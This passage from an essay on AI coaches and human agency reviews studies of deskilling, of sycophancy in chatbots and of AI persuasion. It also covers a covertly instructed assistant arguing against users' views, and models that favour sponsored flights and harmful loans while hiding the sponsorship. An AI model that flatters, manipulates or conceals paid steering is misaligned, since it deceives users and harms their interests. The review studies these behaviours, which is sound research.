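One objection to the claim that people will still need their own judgement is that they depend on calculators, maps and glasses without much harm. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that for easy choices, such as where to eat, it can even be rational to pick from an AI's shortlist because this saves searching. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, don't think that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is any less in control of their life. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people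 need it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values.

Judgement about one's own relationships seems to be a skill people still need when they have an AI coach. Someone using a calculator only has to enter the numbers, but someone using a coach has to notice that her partner has gone quiet and realise that this is worth mentioning. Many decisions also come up in the middle of a conversation. If her partner asks whether she actually wants him to come with her, he expects an answer before she could type the question. A coach in an earpiece might be fast enough, but she would still depend on a company that can raise the price or replace the model with one that gives different advice.

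People could easily miss the loss, because their decisions go well as long as the coach works. But some do worry about it. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed an American they call Travis, who caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Such worries are only weak reassurance, because Travis may be overestimating or underestimating how much he has lost, and the people in the study who shared his concern generally didn't plan to change how they used AI.

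### Unaided judgement after AI use

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fractions trials, some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". After about a dozen problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone.

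In the first trial, people who had been given the AI solved 57% of the later problems, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%). But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The analysis left out 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions. In the second trial, the researchers screened people before anyone got the AI, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear.

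In that trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This suggests that asking for answers is what hurts performance, but people chose how to use the AI. The 37 who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group, so the groups probably also differed in effort or ability, although they had scored similarly on the pretest.

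These trials are good evidence that asking for answers replaces practice. They are weaker evidence about whether people lose skills they already have, because the test came within minutes and the control group had just done a dozen problems unaided.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a different result. People looked for the root cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did not do detectably worse on the questions, and among people with less education, those who had used it did modestly better. But the questions were about the same task, so some people may have remembered what the AI told them.

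In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news pictures and headlines were real, discuss them with GPT-4o, and then judge new ones alone, in three rounds over a month. The discussions improved accuracy by 21% on average, but by the last round accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than in the first. However, accuracy at the start of each round, before anyone talked to the AI, didn't change detectably, and a lasting loss of skill should have shown up there too. The drop may instead have come from boredom, from getting used to being told the answer, or from harder items in later rounds, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

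### Doctors who lost their AI

Doctors may lose some skill within months of starting to use AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study and suspects that over-reliance was part of the cause. The study had no comparison group of doctors without AI, so differences in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

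Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
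| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, mostly because those who found the fewest growths did very few examinations in the last phase. If each doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have been 35.8%. So using the AI did little to improve or harm their own skills.

For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of two, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also didn't help these doctors, so they may not have relied on it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. The Polish result looks more like a reason to keep checking for such losses than an established effect.

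### The Stavanger trial

*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a registered online experiment at the University of Stavanger, may eventually add evidence about managers. People with leadership experience work through three business cases. Half get sound, pre-written AI advice on the first two, and the other half get none. On the third, everyone answers alone and then gets misleading advice, which treats the $90 million a company has already spent on a product as a reason to spend $10 million more.

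The trial mainly tests over-reliance, meaning whether people who have had good advice are more likely to follow bad advice. Participants' first answers to the third case could also show whether two rounds of help had affected their unaided judgement. Data collection ended in September 2026 with 102 eligible leaders, about half the target, and the registration listed no results as of November. With about 50 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, such as 40% of one group and 67% of the other ending up choosing the bad option.

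None of these experiments involved decisions about people's own lives. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that few studies of reliance on AI measure loss of skill.

### The study of 1.5 million conversations

Conversation logs come closer to the decisions people bring to a coach, although nobody in them loses it. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could distort a user's life. Anthropic's summary gives the rates of severe potential:

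| What the conversation could distort | How this might happen to the woman with the job offer | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms, from her account alone, that her partner is manipulating her | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | It tells her that her career should come first, and she accepts this against her own values | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | It writes a message ending the relationship, which she sends unchanged and wouldn't have written | 1 in 6,000 |

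For actions, the severe level means the user hands over many decisions in different parts of their life, so a single scripted message wouldn't count. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind.

The rates were also higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day across all topics, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

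All these figures measure the potential for harm, so they can't be read as rates of harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the chatbot to a doctor, whose expert knowledge and control over prescriptions could harm a patient but usually don't. They also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told it "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

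In a separate sample of user ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's value judgements or scripts, often with regret. People who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The grading was rough. Claude Opus 4.5 gave each conversation one of four levels, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

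The study provides less evidence about dependence. It found signs of severe reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, including some in which people asked whether to shower or eat first. But it examined each conversation separately. Someone who writes that they can't get through the day without Claude might manage well without it, or might have been just as unable to decide before they used it.

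### Daily users who feel more capable

People who use chatbots every day often say they feel empowered. In 2025, Beacock and colleagues, from Google's Jigsaw unit and other teams, studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants recorded examples of their AI use and then gave interviews of about two hours, usually at home or at work. They most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives according to their own goals.

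Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with better emails, more respect from male colleagues and higher pay. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using the chatbot, partly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

People with the least stable lives gained the most. Angela, an American with several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She used her chatbot in place of a best friend who "used to be my ChatGPT", and she credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner. People who doubted themselves deferred to the AI more often. One of them, Lila, got stuck revising work emails, then blamed herself for the wasted time.

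These accounts are evidence of why people keep using chatbots, but weaker evidence that the chatbots made them more capable. The researchers recruited daily users, which excluded people who had tried a chatbot and given it up, and nobody tested the reported gains.

Both studies can be right. Angela may have more control over her life than before but be unable to keep it without the chatbot. If she could still eat well and stand up to managers after the chatbot disappeared, she would have learned something from it. If she couldn't, she would be dependent on it, though possibly still better off than if she had never used it.

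### Coaches designed to prevent dependence

A coach can ask for the user's view before giving its own. If someone wants help replying to a sister, it might ask what they would write, then comment on that draft. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who kept thinking while an AI helped them did better alone afterwards, but it couldn't show that the thinking was the cause. Questions alone may not be enough, since people in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial whose chatbot only asked questions showed no clear advantage once they no longer had it.

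Another approach is to reduce help as the user improves. The most encouraging evidence comes from a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Trattner summarises. Pupils with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice than pupils with no AI, but scored lower later when they worked without it. A tutor designed to support pupils' own work largely prevented the lower scores.

*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a more flexible version with 131 adults learning to program. The tutor first points to where the learner can find the answer. If the learner doesn't use this, it narrows the question with a hint, then offers a contrasting example, and finally makes the decision for them. As soon as the learner uses the help, it goes back to pointing. It gave the full answer in one session in 16, compared with one in six for a tutor meant only to ask questions,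 and it frustrated people less. But learners delegated as much to it as to the other tutors, and the comparison covered only the tasks themselves, so it doesn't show whether anyone later did better alone.

Withholding help can also drive people away. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions when they had the option. A coach's users can avoid its restrictions by opening another chatbot.

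An AI coach that helps with messages might wean the user off its help by writing drafts in the first month, commenting on the user's drafts in the second, and after that looking only at messages the user is worried about. This would be harder for it than for a programming tutor, because it can't always tell whether a blunt reply to a sister is a mistake or what the user meant. Some people also shouldn't be weaned off a coach. Someone with a brain injury, for example, may permanently need one to plan the day.

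A coach can also send people to friends, relatives or professionals. There is little evidence that this works, though it seems sensible, particularly as people in two of the three groups in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. Sharma and colleagues found heavily reliant users who avoided other sources of help even though Claude had recommended them. In about a quarter of the conversations with marked reliance, the person's other support was absent, estranged or rejected, so "talk to a friend" may be useless advice to them. The coach might do better to help them find one person to call and work out what to say.

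A developer could test all three designs together by randomly giving 2,000 volunteers either an ordinary coach or one that combines them, then switching both off for a week after six months. The volunteers could record which decisions they put off, whom they asked instead and how they felt about deciding alone. A third group without a coach would show whether either version had left people worse off than never having one.

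## Flattery and manipulation

A coach that left its users able to decide alone could still mislead them by telling them what they, or somebody else, want them to hear. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts warrant, whether or not anyone planned it. The woman with the job offer might have accepted it before telling her partner, and a chatbot might have assured her that he was overreacting. That would be sycophancy, because the chatbot has heard only her side. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement rather than informing it, and it normally serves someone's aim. If her new employer had secretly paid for the same reassurance, it would be manipulation as well as flattery.

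### Where honest persuasion ends

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion by how the influence works. An honest persuader is open about the goal and offers facts, reasons and evidence, so people change their minds only if these survive scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately weakens that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Both differ from coercion, which takes options away, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented.

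No simple definition of manipulation covers every case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines two popular ones, that manipulation is hidden and that it bypasses rational thought. The first leaves out a coach that guilt-trips someone openly. The second is too broad, because people believe much of what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and that doesn't make the speaker a manipulator. A rough test for a coach is whether its advice would still persuade the user if they knew exactly why they were getting it. This test helps with most cases, though some guilt trips work even on people who see through them.

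A coach may fail to suggest that the woman ask for two remote days a week because it didn't come up with the idea. She then gets worse advice, but nobody has manipulated her. If a recruitment firm runs the coach, earns a fee when she changes jobs and has instructed it not to mention alternatives, the omission is manipulation, even if every sentence she reads is true. Both cases could produce the same transcript, so an outsider would need to see the instructions to tell them apart.

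Manipulation is harder to recognise when the coach is trying to help. Suppose a man asks for lunch ideas, and the coach puts lentil soup at the top of the list because it is better for his heart. This is a mild nudge that he probably wouldn't mind finding out about. If the coach exaggerates the dangers of a burger, it deceives him, even if he lives longer as a result. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, he suffers "process harm", because the coach didn't respect his own deliberation, but no "outcome harm". *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that steering can be good for a population and still be paternalistic towards the individual. If the man had earlier asked the coach to help him eat better, the nudge would serve an aim he chose, but the exaggeration would still be a lie.

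When a runner with bad knees asks which shoes to buy, the coach might recommend a brand that pays to be mentioned. This is manipulation if the coach doesn't clearly label the recommendation as paid, because she will think it is impartial. A clear label would make it an advertisement, which she could discount. The coach might have recommended the same shoes without the payment, but she can't know that.

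The easiest case is a coach that openly raises a public interest. In Forethought's scenario, the coach answers a question from a senator's aide, then separately argues for a pandemic bill. The aide can see which part serves the senator's aims and ignore the rest. If the coach had ranked the bill higher and claimed that voters would love it, it would have manipulated the aide, even if for a good cause.

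### How often models flatter

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, gave more than 11,000 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They counted how often the replies approved of what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate was zero on one set of prompts and nothing can be 49% more than zero. On that reading, the rates were:

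| Prompts | People approved | Models approved |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a signature | – | 47% |

The Reddit figure is the most striking, but people scored zero only because the researchers picked posts where the crowd blamed the author. The figure for general advice is less alarming than it looks because it counts only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on about 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the models approved outright in roughly a quarter of all replies to these requests.

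### What flattery does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a flattering or a critical chatbot. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

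| Experiment | Feeling in the right, flattered compared with criticised | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of the reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People who had been flattered also rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain how it changed people's minds.

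The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of each gap came from flattery and how much from criticism, though the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured people's intentions straight after a chat, not whether they later apologised. Still, a coach that people consult after every quarrel could have this effect repeatedly.

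### Why it didn't help to know that the adviser was an AI

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, an AI wrote every reply, but some participants were told that theirs came from a person. They trusted the source more and rated the advice higher than participants who were told it came from an AI. The label made no detectable difference to how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make up with the other person.

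This fits the finding by Landes and colleagues that people followed moral advice about equally whether they thought GPT-4o or a philosopher had written it. People learn from such a label who wrote the reply, but not what it leaves out. They can trust the adviser less and still accept the pleasant conclusion that they did nothing wrong. A notice such as "this reply is based only on your account" might work better because it identifies the actual fault, though the experiment didn't test one.

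### How training on approval can keep flattery going

If users prefer flattery even slightly, training a chatbot on their ratings can greatly exaggerate that preference. A common method pushes the model towards the preferred kind of reply while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. In a simplified version with two kinds of reply:

$$\text{odds of flattery after} = \text{odds of flattery before} \times \left(\frac{\text{share who prefer flattery}}{\text{share who prefer candour}}\right)^k$$

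The number *k* is larger when training pressure is stronger. Suppose 55% of people prefer the flattering reply and the model starts by flattering half the time. After training, it flatters 55% of the time if *k* is 1, 88% if *k* is 10 and 99.8% if *k* is 30. The model can end up flattering almost everyone, even though 45% of people preferred candour and nobody wanted that outcome.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, models fine-tuned on people's ratings were somewhat more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will correct this, because the flattery that distorts people's judgement also brings them back. But they also cite a 2025 BBC report about the withdrawal of a "dangerously" sycophantic ChatGPT update. Flattery can therefore embarrass a company once it is obvious enough, though a coach that is only slightly too agreeable is unlikely to make the news.

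### Anthropic's measurements and remedy

Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for guidance. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates can't be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues, because they counted approval of actions and often chose prompts where approval was plainly wrong.

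Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere). But this explains very little of the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, because six extra conversations in 100, each with a nine-point higher risk, add only about half a percentage point. Hearing only one side of the story is probably a bigger cause. If a user reports only the cruel things a partner said, agreeing that the partner is cruel looks like a fair reading of the evidence.

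The company concentrated on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Its researchers identified how people pushed back, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built these patterns into the artificial dilemmas they used for training. If a user insisted five times that a friend's silence was an insult, the training would reward an answer that took any new facts into account but didn't give in to repetition.

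To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with replies that appear to be its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, which also had the new training, improved as well. When one user asked for an estimate of their intelligence from their writing, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview replied that it didn't have enough information to judge.

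The new training may well have caused the improvement, but Anthropic doesn't claim to have shown this. Many other things changed between the two versions of Opus, and the company didn't report results for an otherwise identical model trained without the dilemmas. Sycophancy also fell on topics the dilemmas didn't cover, perhaps because the effect of the training carried over, or perhaps because some unrelated change made the model franker about everything. The grader was also a Claude model, so it may share some of the blind spots it was meant to detect. The figures date from April 2026 and may not hold for later models.

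### AI against expert persuaders

Sycophancy makes people more certain of what they already believe. A manipulative coach would have to change their minds, so it matters how persuasive AI is. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites older reviews that found AI about as persuasive as humans, but newer models are more persuasive than even experts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with elite debaters and professional canvassers. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did and 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen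 the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised donations by about 21p and canvassers by about 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims shifted people's views more, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's suspicion that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

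A coach has less of this advantage when the subject is the user's own life. An unrestricted AI conversation contains 37 claims on average, but no model can produce that many checkable claims about the woman's partner, and she would recognise a false one. On pensions, medicines or diets, though, a fluent reply can contain a dozen claims she has never heard before. She may be safer with a short reply that gives the two most important claims and a way to check them.

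The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring about opinions but less so about decisions, because someone who signs a lease after one persuasive conversation is still bound by it when the effect has worn off.

### What makes a model persuasive

The UK AI Security Institute and its academic partners had earlier tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people and 707 political issues. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that further training on examples of persuasive conversations mattered more than model size, and made a small open model as persuasive as much larger ones. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point.

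So a coach wouldn't need much personal data to be persuasive, at least about politics. Such data may matter more for private decisions, because a coach with data showing that someone is lonely could use that to choose its arguments, but there is little evidence either way. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Training a coach on advice uptake could have the same effect, because rewarding it whenever someone acts on its advice trains it to persuade, and it might learn to overstate its case. It would be safer to reward the coach when users reach their own goals, though this would take longer.

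### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of giving an everyday chatbot a hidden agenda. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters spent a month getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

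| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The true effect behind the one-point shift could easily be zero or slightly negative. The main difficulty was that basic income rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. Those who did still moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because the covert argument was usually a passing remark, while the open conversation was entirely about basic income. Timing also exaggerates the contrast between the covert and open results, since people answered immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert remark. People also rated the covert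 version as slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant and were less willing to recommend it to a friend.

This is reassuring about chatbots that try to slip politics into recipes and spreadsheets, but the woman brings up the job with her coach herself and may discuss it for an hour. In a smaller test from the same project that is closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had told either to be balanced or to present a more positive view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, but five times that of eight weeks of covert remarks. So a coach with a hidden bias on the question its user asks could probably influence that user more than the headline result suggests.

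Counting suspicious phrases in transcripts wouldn't be enough to detect manipulation. In nine studies with 10,101 people and Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Advertising and paid recommendations

Companies have a reason to tilt advice when somebody pays them to. ChatGPT began to carry ads in February 2026. By October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers at only 20,000 in late August. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026) reports that the ads appear on the free and Go plans but not on the more expensive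 Plus and Pro plans, so the people whom cheap coaching is supposed to help will see ads next to their advice.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the conversation and runs an auction among advertisers. If the woman writes about moving to another city, she might see an ad for a removal firm. A sponsored placement like this needn't affect the advice. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can chat with after clicking an ad. A sponsored agent can answer objections for as long as the user keeps typing, in the kind of long, fact-filled conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues found so persuasive. The user has at least chosen to talk to a sales agent, but may forget this if the coach and the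 agent write in the same style.

The conflict is sharper when the adviser's instructions include the sponsor's interest. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested prioritising certain airlines that paid commission, but left room to favour the customer. The models had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a much cheaper one that was otherwise as good.

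Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). When customers asked to book with a particular airline, GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored alternative about 90% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored lender 71% of the time, even though the loans would probably harm the user.

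These tests show what models do when an operator asks them to favour sponsors. They don't show that any company has given such an instruction, and the models are about a year old. But the instruction was only a line or two of text, so any business that sets up a coach could write one.

Manipulation can do more harm when an agent makes purchases, because the user may never see the alternatives. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that advertisers and platforms can shape what an agent does through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives, without hacking anything. If the coach recommends a move and the same software books the van, a default supplier could cost the woman an extra £200 without her noticing.

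Companies might not notice either. Travel platforms typically test a new message by checking whether more people book. *TourMart* (2026) points out that this test can't distinguish a message that helps travellers find a better trip from one that steers them to a worse trip with a higher commission, since both raise bookings.

### What disclosure can do

Disclosure is the obvious remedy, and US law already requires some of it. Wu and colleagues explain that the Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking that looks objective but depends on payment as potentially deceptive. Even so, Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, failed to mention the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it recommended a sponsored flight.

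A sponsorship label is more useful than a label that identifies the adviser as an AI, because it gives the user a specific reason for doubt. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted the AI less after learning that a product recommendation was an ad. Labels should have this effect, but it also gives companies a reason to make them easy to overlook. Even with a clear label, the user still doesn't know what the coach would have recommended without the sponsorship.

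Users can sometimes find out whether an AI is steering them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment but had the user first ask for a neutral table comparing the options. In ten open models, this cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0%. It works because the table shows the price to both the user and the model. It did not solve the problem of the harmful loan, and it would be less useful for a decision about moving, where many of the drawbacks are hard to put in a table.

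A single user would see one answer and have no grounds for complaint, but auditors could ask the same questions with and without the sponsor's instructions. If the instructions raised recommendations of the sponsor from 5% to 15%, about 140 questions in each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Auditors would need access to the system as the company runs it, which they are unlikely to get unless the law requires it.

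### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors have stricter obligations than advertisers. A lawyer whose financial interests conflict with a client's generally can't act for that client without the client's informed consent, and US law forbids companies from paying doctors to refer patients covered by public health programmes. A duty of loyalty for AI coaches would similarly require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own when its coach gives advice. Existing rules don't go that far. A coach that recommends a worse product may deceive nobody if it labels the recommendation clearly and honestly. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Persuading a user to buy an overpriced flight would probably not meet that threshold.

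Under such a duty, the recruitment firm couldn't tell its coach to hide the woman's alternatives, and the shoe company couldn't buy a recommendation. The coach could still raise the pandemic bill with the aide, provided it kept the argument separate from the advice the aide had asked for and didn't let it change that advice. A loyal coach wouldn't have to take the user's side in every quarrel. A good lawyer tells a client when the case is weak, and a coach that calls a user's partner unreasonable after hearing only one side tells her what she wants to hear at the expense of her interests.

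The analogy is limited because a lawyer knows who the client is and when the work begins, while a chatbot may go from a recipe to advice about a divorce in one conversation. The law could apply the duty whenever someone asks what they should do in their own life. Anthropic's classifier could already recognise such requests, though imperfectly. Breaches would be hard to prove from one conversation, so a regulator would have to rely on audits like those described above. The duty would also have to cover the company's interest in keeping people chatting, since even a coach with no sponsors could flatter its subscribers for that reason.

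A strict duty would cost little advertising revenue for now, which weakens the objection that ads pay for free access and that the duty would take coaching away from people who can't afford a subscription. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising revenue at $1 billion a year and its weekly users at more than a billion, which is less than a dollar a year per user. A ban on paid recommendations would still allow labelled ads, and even a ban on all ads in conversations about personal decisions would cost only part of that revenue. The loss could grow, because advertising is growing fast and conversations about jobs or money may be worth more to advertisers than most.

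## When everyone gets the same advice

An AI coach could be completely loyal to each of its users and still give millions of them the same advice. Researchers call this monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop everywhere, which one disease can wipe out.

Shared advice can make people more alike in four ways. They may read the same wording, such as a sympathetic opening followed by numbered considerations. They may choose the same options, prioritise the same values, or make the same errors.

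Any of these can happen without the others. Two people may get an identical reply that ends "do what matters most to you", and one may move while the other stays. Two people may take the same job, one for the salary and the other to live near her mother. A coach may persuade a thousand people to put work first, and they may still go into many different careers. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, conversations pushed people's values in a common direction, but neither their values nor the advice they wrote became detectably more alike.

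People can even share an error while making different choices. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven models from five companies how much of a household's savings should be in stocks. They described 800 real American households twice, changing only the answer to a question about willingness to take risks. This change moved the recommended share by 24 to 35 percentage points. But 41% of people in the underlying survey gave a different answer when asked again two years later. All seven models probably put too much weight on one unreliable answer, and this shared error would lead their clients to hold very different portfolios.

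### One adviser for 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people each have a separate 10% chance of making a bad choice. On average 100 of them will choose badly, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. Now suppose they all follow the same advice from one adviser that is wrong 10% of the time. The average is still 100 bad choices, and each person's risk is still 10%, but there is now a 90% chance that nobody chooses badly and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

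This hardly matters for many decisions. If the mistake is an overpriced phone contract, the total cost is the same in the long run. It matters much more when people depend on each other, or on a shared service, after something goes wrong. Suppose the mistake is a career change that fails, and the local retraining scheme has 150 places. Everyone who needs a place gets one if the mistakes are separate, but 850 people go without if the mistake is shared. Similarly, someone who has saved too little for retirement might move in with a sister who saved enough, but not if the same coach led them both to save too little.

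Copies of one model don't err in perfect unison, though they come fairly close. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far errors coincided when copies of the same model answered 50 forecasting questions. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

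$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

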